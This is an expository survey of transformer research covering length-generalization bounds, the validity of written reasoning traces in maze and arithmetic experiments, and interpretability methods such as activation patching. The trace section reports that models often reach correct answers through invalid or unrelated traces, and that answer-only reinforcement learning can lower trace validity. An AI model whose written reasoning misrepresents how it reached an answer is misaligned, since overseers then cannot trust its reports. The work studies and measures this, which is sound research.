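The guarantee for the idealized learner holds once the training inputs reach some length, but it provides no way to calculate that length. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee) derives the first bounds on this length, for simplified transformers with one or two layers.

A general bound is a length $N$ such that any two programs of a given size that disagree on some string also disagree on one no longer than $N$. A learner that has seen the right answers for all strings up to length $N$ can then rule out every wrong program of that size. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer et al., March 2026) proved that no algorithm can calculate such an $N$ for C-RASP in general, even if programs nest one count inside another only once.

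Their proof encodes equations as strings. To express 2 × 3 = 6, for instance, take

$$xx\;\; zzyZZY\;\; zzyZZY\;\; zzyZZY,$$

which has two x's, three y's and six z's. The capital letters are extra symbols that help with checking. At every y, the number of z's minus the number of Z's must equal the number of x's, and at every Y there must be as many Z's as z's. C-RASP can check both conditions, along with the order of the letters.

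Any polynomial equation in whole numbers breaks down into additions and multiplications, so for each equation there is a program that accepts exactly the strings that encode a solution. This program behaves differently from one that rejects everything only if the equation has a solution. If $N$ were computable, an algorithm could determine whether any equation has a solution by trying all strings up to length $N$. But Matiyasevich showed, in settling Hilbert's tenth problem, that no algorithm can do this for every equation.

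The theorem shows that no general rule can take the size of the unknown program and return a safe training length. Each task still has some sufficient length, which need not be enormous for ordinary tasks and is modest for majority.

The proof also assumes that attention can average over any number of positions without rounding, but real hardware rounds. With 1,001 a's and 1,000 b's, the average in the majority example is about 0.0005, and on a long enough string with the same margin it will round to zero. Yang and colleagues showed that transformers with fixed precision throughout match a weaker language, which can add counts and compare them with fixed thresholds but can't subtract one count from another, so it can't express majority.

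In exchange, there is a computable bound on string length, which grows exponentially with the size of the program. Sometimes a string that long is necessary. For example, the condition "at least 1,048,576 a's" takes only about 20 binary digits to write, but no string shorter than 1,048,576 characters can distinguish it from a program that always outputs no.

### Compressed strings

Such a string is long but very repetitive, so it can be described briefly as "a, 1,048,576 times". In September, Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, proved more generally that if two programs in the fixed-precision language, or two C-RASP programs without nested counts, disagree anywhere, they disagree on some string whose compressed description is only polynomially long in the size of the programs. There are exponentially many descriptions of that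 length, so exponentially many training strings are enough. The earlier bound was doubly exponential.

This helps with an apparent counterexample to the theory. If parity applies only to strings with at most $2k$ a's, it does have a program:

$$\#a = 0 \;\text{ or }\; \#a = 2 \;\text{ or }\; \dots \;\text{ or }\; \#a = 2k.$$

Yet transformers don't generalize on this task even for moderate $k$. Zetzsche and colleagues point out that the program has to list every even number, so its length grows in proportion to $k$ and the bound on the number of training strings grows exponentially. The program for "more than $k$ a's" needs only enough digits to write $k$, so the bound for that task is polynomial in $k$. Their models generalized almost perfectly on it.

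The explanation is plausible but unproved, because an upper bound shows only that a given number of strings is enough, and fewer might be too. The explanation does restore the 2023 conjecture's requirement that the program be short, which later versions had dropped.

### A few long strings or many short ones

A developer with a limited amount of data has to choose between longer strings and more of them. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, analysed this choice for fixed-precision transformers. Their bound for $N$ random training strings of length up to $K$ is, with high probability,

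$$\text{error on longer strings} \le \frac{\rho B}{N\, a(K)}, \qquad a(K) = \Pr\big[\text{Bin}(K, 1/s) \ge C\big].$$

Here $s$ is the number of letters in the alphabet, $\rho = s/(s-1)$, $B$ measures the networks' complexity, and $C$ is a length at which all the relevant behaviour can appear. $a(K)$ is the chance of at least $C$ successes in $K$ tries, each succeeding with probability $1/s$. It is a cautious estimate of the fraction of training strings that are long enough to be informative.

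With two letters and $C = 10$, $a(10)$ is 1/1,024 and $a(20)$ is about 0.59. Doubling the length therefore cuts the number of strings that the bound requires by a factor of about 600. Beyond roughly $K = sC$, most strings are informative, so making them longer helps little.

One of their test tasks shows the reason. A model has to decide whether all 15 letters of an alphabet appear in a string. About three in a million random 15-letter strings contain all of them, compared with about 78% of random 60-letter strings. Even a large training set of short strings would have almost no positive examples.

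Henry and colleagues found the same pattern on this task and two others when they used ordinary gradient training and tested the models on strings five times as long as those in training. The experiments support the shape of the trade-off but not its exact numbers. The bound's constants are far too large to give a realistic training length, and it assumes a learner that either picks any network that fits the data or draws one at random from those that do.

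### Training on a longer related task

Transformers can learn to handle longer inputs on one task from long examples of a related task. In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained six-layer transformers to add numbers of up to 16 digits, written with the units first. Models trained only on addition failed on longer numbers, but those that also learned to subtract numbers of up to 32 digits could often add numbers of that length too. The researchers found similar effects for copying text and for mazes. Learning to find shortest paths in 64-node mazes helped a model perform depth-first search in mazes larger than the 32-node maximum it had practised on.

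Longer examples of a task that had the same format as addition, but only required copying the first number, gave no improvement, so seeing long inputs was not enough. In most cases, as transfer between two tasks improved, they also came to depend on more of the same attention heads. This suggests that the tasks share mechanisms, as related algorithms share circuits in graph networks, but the evidence is only a correlation.

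The transfer was unreliable. With the same data, it succeeded from some random starting weights and failed from others, and accuracy on 17 to 32 digits swung up and down during training. Accuracy on addition also stayed low beyond 32 digits, the maximum length for subtraction in training. So the models had learned to add only within the range of lengths that subtraction had covered.

Earlier training on ordinary text also helped models handle longer inputs. Cai and colleagues fine-tuned successive versions of SmolLM-360M, a small language model, on short sums and short mazes. Versions that had been trained on more text did better on longer sums and mazes, even though the symbols for the maze squares were new to them. The experiments behind C-RASP train models from random weights on a single task, so they don't measure any such benefit.

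Those experiments also don't establish limits for current frontier systems, which are much larger, write out intermediate steps and can run code. Even in C-RASP, writing out steps makes more computations possible. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) gives a C-RASP program that finds the parity of a string this way. The program writes "even" and "odd" in turn until it has written one more word than the string has 1s, and the last word is the answer.

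## Written reasoning traces and the answers they accompany

A model that writes "even" and "odd" in turn can work through a string of any length, because every word it writes becomes input for the next one. Large reasoning models similarly write in ordinary language before they answer, from a few lines to many pages, and readers tend to take this text as a record of how the model found the answer.

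Free-flowing text is hard to check mechanically, so researchers have trained smaller models to write traces in a fixed format, where a program can check every step. These models often give the right answer after an invalid trace, and some did better after training on traces from other problems.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) calls a trace valid if its steps are sound, and faithful if it reflects what the model relied on internally. Most of the experiments below measure validity. A model could write a valid trace but compute its answer some other way, or make a mistake in one line but still rely on all the others.

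### Searching a maze in writing

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained transformers with about 380 million parameters to find routes through mazes on a 30×30 grid. Each training example was a single string containing the maze, the steps of the A* search algorithm, and the route. The models started from random weights and learned to predict each token (the unit of a language model's input and output) from the tokens before it. At test time, they received only the maze and generated the search steps and the route.

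A* keeps an open list of cells that it has found but not yet explored. At each step it takes the cell with the lowest value of

$$f = g + h,$$

where $g$ is the number of moves from the start and $h$ is the distance to the goal if there were no walls. It closes that cell and adds the free neighbours to the open list. Take a grid with three columns and two rows, where the start is (0, 0), the goal is (2, 0), and there is a wall between them at (1, 0). The trace begins

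`create 0 0 c0 c2, close 0 0 c0 c2, create 0 1 c1 c3, close 0 1 c1 c3`

and continues through (1, 1) and (2, 1) until it closes the goal. Each entry gives a cell's position, followed by $g$ and $h$.

The checking program replays these operations on its own lists. It rejects the whole trace if any entry is malformed, enters a wall, adds a cell that isn't next to the one just closed, or closes a cell that isn't on the open list. It also rejects a trace that doesn't reach the goal, or one followed by a route other than the one the search found. The route gets a separate score, and counts as correct if it is legal and reaches the goal.

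One model trained on 500,000 mazes without loops. It solved 79.9% of new mazes of this kind, and 97.7% of its correct routes came with valid traces. Another trained on 500,000 grids with randomly scattered walls, and the figures were 56.2% and 81.1%. To test longer searches, Valmeekam and colleagues trained a third model on 50,000 loop-free mazes whose A* traces had 1,000 to 3,500 tokens:

| Length of the A* trace | Correct routes | Valid traces among correct routes |
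|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 tokens | 72.8% | 93.2% |
| 1,000–3,500 (as in training) | 67.8% | 87.9% |
| 3,500–4,000 | 35.0% | 61.7% |
| 4,000–4,500 | 16.2% | 51.8% |

Longer traces would be invalid more often even if the error rate per entry stayed constant, because they have more entries. An entry takes about five tokens, so a typical trace of the training length has around 450 entries. If errors are independent, 87.9% validity means about one error in 3,500 entries. At that rate, about 78% of the longest traces would be valid. Only 51.8% are, which implies an error rate nearly three times as high, so length alone doesn't explain the drop. Errors are still rare in the longest traces, at about one in 1,300 entries.

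A legal search didn't always determine the answer either. Across five types of test maze, the first two models wrote a different route from the one the search had found after about one in six or seven of their legal searches. Graph networks' answers can likewise be inconsistent with their predicted hints. The transformer still has access to the maze while it writes the route, so it doesn't have to use the trace.

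Trace length also did not reliably indicate how hard a problem was. The rank correlation between the length of the loop-free model's traces and the length of the search A* needed was 0.98 on familiar mazes but 0.02 on the grids with scattered walls. Valmeekam and colleagues also gave the model 100 grids with the start and goal in open space. It solved five, and often kept writing until it reached the 32,000-token limit.

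### Traces from the wrong maze

If traces help because they teach the model to search, a trace from another maze should be useless. Valmeekam and colleagues tested this by shuffling the traces among the training problems. Each example still had the right route for its maze, but the trace between them described a search of a different one. These are the percentages of correct routes:

| Training data | Loop-free mazes | Long corridors | Caves | Scattered walls |
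|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop-free, no traces | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Loop-free, correct traces | 79.9 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Loop-free, swapped traces | 83.3 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Scattered walls, correct traces | 40.8 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Scattered walls, swapped traces | 45.8 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

The swapped models wrote no valid traces. Yet training on loop-free mazes gave slightly better results with swapped traces than with correct ones, and far better than with none. The largest gap was on caves, which a random walk carves out of solid wall. The swapped model trained on scattered walls solved 95.4% of caves, compared with 62.1% for the model trained on correct traces. A second pair of training runs gave 87.8% and 66.3%.

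The swapped model was better overall. Its lead was just as wide on the mazes used in training (89.1% against 56.2%), so the cave result isn't evidence that swapped traces help with unfamiliar mazes in particular. The swapped model may have done better partly because correct traces are hard to write. Each entry in a correct trace depends on the maze and on everything the search has done so far, while a swapped trace only has to look like a typical search. The model trained on correct traces produced malformed output 31% of the time, compared with 4% for the swapped model. Valmeekam and colleagues give no result for training on scattered walls without traces, so it is unclear how much the swapped traces themselves contributed.

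They also mixed correct and swapped traces in different proportions. Accuracy was lower with a mixture than with either kind alone, so they concluded that consistency matters more than meaning. Mixed data may also be harder to learn from because the model can't predict which kind of trace comes next.

The results look different in a larger model that had already learned from ordinary text. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on loop-free mazes, with the A* steps written as English sentences. It solved 99.7% of new loop-free mazes without traces, 100% with correct traces and 98.0% with swapped ones. Correct traces helped a great deal on mazes with long corridors, where the scores were 78.2%, 99.3% and 76.6%. Swapped traces gave this model almost no advantage over having no traces, and on caves they made it much worse (38.1% against 61.5%), although the researchers call these results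 largely consistent with the others.

### Rewarding only the answer

Developers of large reasoning models usually add a stage of reinforcement learning in which a program scores the final answers. A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model makes several attempts at each problem, and attempt $i$, with reward $r_i$, receives the credit

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

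If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, each correct attempt gets a score of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and the tokens in the wrong ones less likely. An illegal step in a correct attempt gets the same credit as a legal step.

Valmeekam and colleagues applied GRPO to their maze models. These are the results for the model trained on correct traces of scattered-wall mazes, tested on new mazes of the same kind:

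| Stage of GRPO | Correct routes | Valid traces among correct routes | Mazes with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 56.2% | 81.1% | 46% |
| Halfway | 82.4% | 65.3% | 54% |
| End | 89.1% | 43.4% | 39% |

The last column, the product of the other two, shows that validity fell for a different reason in each half. In the first half, the model gained correct routes with both valid and invalid traces, but more with invalid ones. In the second half, valid traces themselves became less common. The most common new error was closing a cell that wasn't on the open list.

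This didn't happen to every model. In the one trained on correct traces of loop-free mazes, answer accuracy rose from 79.9% to 89.6% and trace validity from 97.1% to 98.2%. The swapped version's accuracy rose from 83.3% to 99.5%, though none of its traces were valid. Rewarding correct answers therefore doesn't reliably make traces less valid, but it doesn't correct invalid ones.

*When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) offers a theory of when training on such rewards teaches correct steps. In this theory, the result depends on how much a correct step improves the chance of a correct final answer, given how well the model handles the rest of the problem. If the model reaches the correct answer 40% of the time after the right first step but 50% after a wrong one, because it has learned a shortcut from there, the reward will favour the wrong step.

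Studies of traces in ordinary language rely on looser measures. *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (2025) used language models to look for errors in solutions to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning on answers made neighbouring steps fit together better, especially on problems the model had newly learned to solve. The paper warns that a solution can be locally coherent in this way and still be invalid.

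*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measured whether a second model could predict the answer from the trace alone, and how much the trace affected the answer. It concludes that rewarding answers is not enough to ensure either. But both measures improved when the model first trained on a small set of good traces, and kept improving during reinforcement learning. This initial training seems to help, although the scattered-wall maze model had trained only on correct traces and the validity of its traces still fell. A more direct remedy is to reward the steps as well. *VeriLogic* (2026) does this for logic problems by splitting each solution into judgments and proofs that a program can check.

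### School arithmetic with a checker

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) reports similar experiments on word problems from iGSM, a generator that Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Physics of Language Models*. In one problem, each manatee has 18 ilea (sections of gut), each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than a manatee has ilea, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as each marsh has manatees. The question is how many organs each marsh has. Arithmetic is modulo 23, so the trace gives 21 manatees per marsh, 21 glands per manatee, 21 + 18 = 16 organs per manatee, and 21 × 16 = 14 organs per marsh. The problem also mentions walruses, which the solution doesn't need.

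The checker confirms that the trace defines every quantity before using it, computes each one from the right inputs, contains no arithmetic mistakes and ends with the quantity in the question. Adding the 21 manatees instead of the 21 glands to the 18 ilea would give the right number but make the trace invalid.

Puduppully and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter model only on correct traces, for problems with up to 15 operations. They tested it on 4,096 problems at each level of difficulty. At 15 operations, 98.8% of its answers were correct, and only 0.5% of those correct answers came with an invalid trace. At 20 operations, 83.3% were correct, and 7.5% of those had an invalid trace. At 23, 58.0% were correct, and 31.6% of those had an invalid trace. Training for twice as long hardly changed these results.

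At 23 operations, 750 correct answers had invalid traces. In 352 of them, the trace contained something the checker couldn't parse, such as a symbol the model had never defined. In 377, the trace was well formed and its arithmetic was right, but a step used the wrong input. Most of these errors were harmless, because in 234 cases the wrong input gave the same value as the right one, and in 119 a later multiplication by zero cancelled the error.

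Looking only at correct answers makes errors in the trace seem less harmful than they are, because it leaves out the errors that led to wrong answers. A valid trace was still a strong sign of a correct answer, even on the hardest problems. Over all 4,096 problems at this level, the model was right 94% of the time after a valid trace and 32% of the time after an invalid one.

Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on damaged traces. Some received traces from other problems, as in the maze study. For others, the researchers took the first 10%, 30% or more of the sentences in each trace and put all their tokens in random order. These are the percentages of correct answers:

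| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% shuffled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% shuffled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| All shuffled | 66.6 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Swapped | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

Always answering 0 would score about 15%, because any product with a zero in it is zero. The swapped model was therefore close to guessing on the long problems. Its 82% average on problems of up to 15 operations comes mostly from the short ones. It was almost always right with up to four operations, but got only 30% right with eleven.

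The models trained on shuffled traces never wrote a valid trace, but shuffling the first 10% did not reduce accuracy. In two examples, later steps depended on the scrambled part. In one, a model wrote an unreadable block of tokens containing the numbers 13 and 22, then used them correctly as the values of two quantities it had never properly defined. In the other, the model took the wrong number from the block, and the error carried through to the answer.

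### Why swapped traces helped in one task and not the other

Swapped traces raised accuracy on loop-free mazes from 10% to 83%, but in arithmetic they gave slightly worse results than no traces. Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the results differed because the problems were hard in different ways. The unfamiliar mazes had a different layout on a grid of the same size, while the harder arithmetic problems needed more steps in sequence.

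A swapped trace can't store intermediate results for the current problem. The arithmetic model wrote almost the same three lines about canned peas and broth for two unrelated problems. Such text still gives a transformer more positions to compute at, but the model has to do all its work on the problem within its fixed number of layers. Puduppully and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Pfau and colleagues that fits this explanation. In that experiment, meaningless filler tokens worked nearly as well as real steps on a task whose parts a model can compute in parallel, but they didn't seem to replace steps that must happen in order.

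The form of the answer may also matter. Unlike an arithmetic answer, which is one number, a route is a long series of moves. Each move the model writes becomes input for the next, so the route itself can serve as a trace. Qwen3-8B scored nearly perfectly without traces, which shows that a model can solve these mazes without first writing out a search, though it was much larger than the other models and had learned from other text. Perhaps the small models needed something else in the traces, rather than the steps themselves, to make training work.

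Valmeekam and colleagues report their length test only for a model trained on correct traces. Running it on models trained on swapped traces would help to decide whether sequential steps are what matters. If they are, swapped traces should lose their advantage as the mazes require longer searches.

### Do short solutions show planning?

Ye and colleagues had drawn a much more positive conclusion from iGSM. They gave three main reasons for thinking that their models learned to reason and even to plan.

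- The models solved problems longer than any in training. Ye and colleagues counted a solution only if every step was valid.
- The solutions almost never included unnecessary steps, so the models seemed to know in advance which quantities they would need.
- A simple decoder could read this from the hidden states before the model wrote its first step. It identified the necessary quantities with 98.7% accuracy on problems with 20 operations. When a model did include an unnecessary quantity, the decoder had usually marked it as necessary beforehand.

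The two groups disagree partly because their models performed differently. Ye and colleagues report 76.8% fully valid solutions at 23 operations. Puduppully and colleagues followed the same recipe but got 39.7%, or 41.3% with twice the training, and they don't explain the gap.

They also dispute that short solutions are evidence of planning. When they trained a model on traces that computed every quantity in the problem, only 40% of its solutions to 15-operation problems were free of unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% for the ordinary model. This shows that models copy the style of their training traces. But to leave unnecessary steps out of a new problem's solution, a model still needs some way to tell which steps are unnecessary.

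Their other objection is stronger. Every training question asks about the last quantity in a chain, the one that nothing else depends on, so a model that always computed towards the end of the chain would appear to select what the question needs. To distinguish these two behaviors, the researchers kept the text of each problem and asked about a different quantity. In a version with many irrelevant sentences, among correct answers to problems generated with 20 operations, the share containing unnecessary steps rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. Nearly all the extra steps belonged to the chain for the original question.

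The old pattern clearly had some influence. Yet about 90% of the correct solutions to these changed questions contained no unnecessary steps, although each problem had 6 to 15 irrelevant sentences. A model that always worked to the end of the chain would have included far more unnecessary steps. The result therefore weakens the evidence for planning but doesn't rule planning out, and it has little effect on the decoder's results.

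### How much an invalid trace proves

Puduppully and colleagues acknowledge that a model may have done useful reasoning internally even when its trace is invalid. The checker's all-or-nothing verdict can also hide how much of a trace is right. Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026), in *Boule or Baguette?*, measured both. They fine-tuned language models to write a proof in the proof-checking language Lean and then decide whether a statement in logic is true. They checked the output of a 7-billion-parameter version on four types of statement.

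On statements built only from "if … then", the model gave the right verdict 59% of the time, but only 39% of those verdicts came with a fully correct trace. On average, the first 73.5% of the steps in a trace were valid. For the other three types of statement, between 62.5% and 90.5% of right verdicts had a fully correct trace. These traces can include attempts that the model abandons, and an invalid step in one of them makes the whole trace count as incorrect, even if the final proof is sound. This seems to be rare, since it affected only one of the 82 reference proofs in the sample.

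Writing out steps can also make answers worse. On the type of statement that needed the longest proofs, models that wrote a proof first were right 36.6% of the time, compared with 83.4% for models that answered directly. About half of the proofs ended without a verdict. But on the most varied type, writing a proof raised accuracy from 78.6% to 88.3%.

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that people should stop treating such text as a model's thoughts. Besides the maze experiments, they cite a study in which models fine-tuned to answer questions did better after training on incorrect traces than on correct ones. They also cite an experiment in which seeing a trace made people more willing to accept wrong answers. Their alternative is to think of a trace as an addition to the prompt. For a task $T$, there may be some text $PA$ such that

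$$\Pr[\text{model solves } T \text{ given } T + PA] > \Pr[\text{model solves } T \text{ given } T],$$

and training teaches the model to produce it. Nothing requires that text to make sense to a reader. Kambhampati and colleagues call this idea speculative, and it is compatible with almost any result, because a correct derivation is also text that helps. The arithmetic results count against a stronger claim that content doesn't matter, since on long problems only traces with usable intermediate values beat having no trace.

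The papers are also not all independent of one another, because Kambhampati is an author of the maze study, the arithmetic study and the position paper. Tong and colleagues, however, found a similar gap separately.

It is uncertain how far any of this applies to the largest reasoning models. Kambhampati and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't show users the raw traces of their main models, which makes it hard for outsiders to check them. Where traces are available, *VeryTrace* (2026) proposes translating them into typed steps, such as an assumption, a calculation or a deduction, that a program can check. The translation could itself cause errors by repairing a bad step or spoiling a good one.

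## Checking the mechanism from inside the network

Because a model's written steps can differ from its internal computation, researchers also test the computation directly. They change part of the network while it runs and compare the result with the effect expected under the supposed algorithm. These tests are stronger evidence than correct answers, but more than one algorithm can fit the results, and a network that passes on familiar inputs may fail on new ones. In one study of 270 small transformers, some attention patterns occurred alongside a rule that they weakened.

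### Matching interventions

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, treat a network and an algorithm as two causal models of the same task, one detailed and one simple. To compare them, a researcher assigns each variable in the algorithm its own group of neurons, along with a rule for translating the group's activity into the variable's value. Some neurons may belong to no variable. Together, these rules form a mapping $\tau$ from states of the network to states of the algorithm. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if

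$$\tau\big(\text{network after } i\big) = \text{algorithm after } \omega(i)$$

for every intervention $i$ on the neurons that has a counterpart $\omega(i)$ in the algorithm. Changing the neurons and then translating the result must give the same state as making the translated change in the algorithm.

The usual intervention is an interchange. The researcher runs the network on one input, records the activity of one group of neurons, and pastes it into a run on another input. The researcher then does the same with the corresponding variable in the algorithm. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. If the two inputs in each swap are identical, the swaps change nothing and the measure reduces to ordinary accuracy.

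A network with three hidden neurons, taken from Geiger and colleagues' paper, makes this concrete. It finds the larger of two positive numbers:

$$Y_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad Y_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \quad Y_3 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2),$$
$$\text{output} = \tfrac{1}{2}(Y_1 + Y_2 + Y_3).$$

For inputs 2 and 5, the neurons have values 0, 3 and 7, and the output is 5. One candidate algorithm compares the two numbers and copies the larger. Another adds the gap between the numbers to their sum and halves the total. Both always give the correct answer, and a decoder could read either the result of the comparison or the gap from $Y_1$ and $Y_2$.

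A swap separates them. For 7 and 3, $Y_1$ is 4 and $Y_2$ is 0. Pasted into the run on 2 and 5, where $Y_3$ is still 7, they give an output of (4 + 0 + 7)/2 = 5.5. The first algorithm would now hold the result "the first number is larger" and output 2. The second would use a gap of 4 and output 5.5, as the network does. (Geiger and colleagues simplify this network to the compare-and-copy version as an illustration, but the swap shows that the two match only in undisturbed runs.)

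In a trained network, a variable is often spread over many neurons that also carry other information. Distributed alignment search uses gradient descent to find a rotation of the hidden state that puts the variable in a few coordinates. Geiger and colleagues describe a network trained to judge whether two pairs of shapes are either both matched or both unmatched. The obvious algorithm is to compare the shapes in each pair and then compare the results. This algorithm was not apparent from the network's weights, but the search found a rotation under which it was an abstraction of the network.

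### Patching and ablation

Researchers often don't have a complete algorithm to test and only want to know which parts of a network matter for a behaviour. Activation patching uses the same kind of swap to find them. It compares a clean input, which produces the behaviour, with a corrupted input, which doesn't. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), pasting a part's clean activity into the corrupted run tests whether that part is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while pasting its corrupted activity into the clean run tests whether the part is necessary to maintain the behaviour. Ablation is similar, but can also replace a part's activity with zero or an average.

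In the example network, let the clean input be 2 and 5 and the corrupted input 1 and 1:

| Run | $Y_1$ | $Y_2$ | $Y_3$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Corrupted, with clean $Y_2$ | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Corrupted, with clean $Y_3$ | 0 | 0 | 7 | 3.5 |
| Corrupted, with clean $Y_2$ and $Y_3$ | 0 | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| Clean, with corrupted $Y_2$ | 0 | 0 | 7 | 3.5 |
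| Clean, with corrupted $Y_3$ | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |

$Y_2$ and $Y_3$ together restore the right answer, but neither is sufficient alone. Both are necessary and $Y_1$ makes no difference, so the circuit seems to consist of $Y_2$ and $Y_3$.

If the second number is larger in every test, this circuit will pass them all, because it just returns the second number on those inputs. But on 5 and 2, the full network outputs 5 and the circuit outputs 3.5.

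The two directions of patching can also give different results. If either of two parts is enough to do the job, removing one changes nothing, so a test of necessity misses both. A test of sufficiency can miss parts that must work together, because restoring only one of them achieves little.

A patch can even create an effect that never occurs in normal use. Suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers. The first is 1 for input A and −1 for input B, but nothing later in the network uses it. The second would change the output, but it is 0 for both inputs. Replacing B's component along the diagonal direction (1, 1) with A's turns B's state from (−1, 0) into (0, 1), and the output changes. The diagonal appears to carry the relevant information, although the network normally uses neither number to distinguish these inputs. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes this illusion,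 which is a particular risk for methods that search for a direction to patch.

### Several explanations can pass

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the explanations that pass such tests in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. It contained 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly, and each circuit had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates. The researchers also searched the network for matches to two candidate algorithms and found 159 mappings with perfect interchange accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

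These numbers partly reflect how simple the task is. Two true-or-false inputs have only four combinations, which leaves few swaps that could show an explanation is wrong. Networks that had to compute several logic gates at once had fewer valid explanations, at least up to four gates. The median number of circuit interpretations rose with network width, from 38 with two neurons per layer to 910,000 with five. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one. It is easier to argue that an explanation is unique when theory determines the smallest possible circuit, as it does for Bellman-Ford.

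Circuits are only one format for explaining a network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recounts how researchers in the 1990s grouped the hidden states of recurrent networks and described the networks as finite-state machines.

Méloux and colleagues consider whether an explanation needs to be unique, since several might be equally useful for prediction and control. This is reasonable if the explanations agree on the inputs of interest. But explanations that agree on every tested input can disagree on new ones. For example, "return the second number" and "return the larger number" give the same answer when the second number is larger, but different answers when the first is larger.

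### Brackets: counting or nesting

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) studied that problem in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* by training 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. The training data fitted two rules. The counting rule accepts a string if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. The nesting rule also requires that the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones at any point as the string is read from left to right.

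| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Used in |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | accept | accept | training |
| `()))` | reject | reject | training |
| `())(` | accept | reject | out-of-distribution test only |

The models had one, two or three layers and differed in their number of attention heads, weight decay, starting weights and order of training data. All reached at least 99% accuracy on strings like those in training. Li and colleagues then tested them on 1,000 strings for which the rules give different answers.

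The models formed three clusters. One followed the counting rule, and 66 models accepted every new string. Another leaned towards the nesting rule, but less consistently. Only 28 models rejected at least 90% of the new strings, and three rejected them all. The third cluster consisted of 18 one-layer models that used only the first bracket, accepting the string if it was an opening one. This rule gets half of the negative examples wrong, so the models couldn't have used it on familiar strings. Li and colleagues suspect that it was left over from early training and that other parts of the model overrode it on familiar inputs. The rule appeared only in models trained without weight decay.

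None of the one-layer models learned the nesting rule. Two-layer models mostly tended towards it, and three-layer models varied widely. Weight decay made the counting rule more common in one- and three-layer models but favoured the nesting rule in two-layer models. This is more evidence that the "simplest" rule depends on the architecture.

### Predicting the rule from attention

Li and colleagues wanted to predict each model's rule without showing it any of the new strings, so they examined the attention from the end of a familiar string to each bracket in it. In some heads, this attention separated positions that break the nesting rule, where closing brackets outnumber opening ones, from all the others. The researchers called a head hierarchical if it did this on at least 80% of the relevant strings.

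Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head rejected more than half of the new strings. However, only 68% of the models that rejected more than half had such a head, so some models evidently applied the rule in a way that left no visible pattern.

Part of this success could come from the training settings, because depth and weight decay strongly affect which rule a model learns. Li and colleagues therefore measured how often each predictor ranked a nesting model above a non-nesting one, where chance is 0.5. On held-out models, the predictor based on hierarchical heads scored 0.85, while the one based only on training settings scored 0.95. When the held-out models had a combination of depth and weight decay that was not used to fit the predictors, the score for settings fell to 0.54 and the score for heads fell to 0.73. This suggests that the attention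 patterns contain some information that the settings don't, although they also predicted less reliably on new combinations.

### Patterns that oppose the rule

The obvious explanation is that hierarchical heads carry out the nesting rule. To test it, Li and colleagues ablated the attention by making every head attend equally to all earlier positions. They distinguished two main types of hierarchical head:

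- Violation-detecting heads attend to positions that break the nesting rule. When the researchers ablated the attention in models with these heads, the models followed the nesting rule less, as expected.
- Sign-matching heads attend to rule-breaking positions only if the last position also breaks the rule. Otherwise they attend to the legal positions. Models with these heads followed the nesting rule *more* after the ablation.

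Sign-matching heads were about as strongly associated with nesting as violation-detecting heads, yet they worked against it. Ablating one head at a time, or replacing its attention with an average pattern, gave similar results. Li and colleagues suggest that these heads may be a side effect of learning to nest, or that they malfunction on new strings. The second idea is plausible because every new string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so its last position is always legal. A sign-matching head will then attend to the legal positions rather than to those that show the string is badly nested.

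The reversal appears only when the heads are sorted by their behaviour on the new strings. When Li and colleagues sorted them by their behaviour on familiar strings, as they had for the predictions, ablation tended to reduce nesting for both types. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to attending to violations on the new ones, so the patterns that oppose the rule are not exactly the same as those that predicted it.

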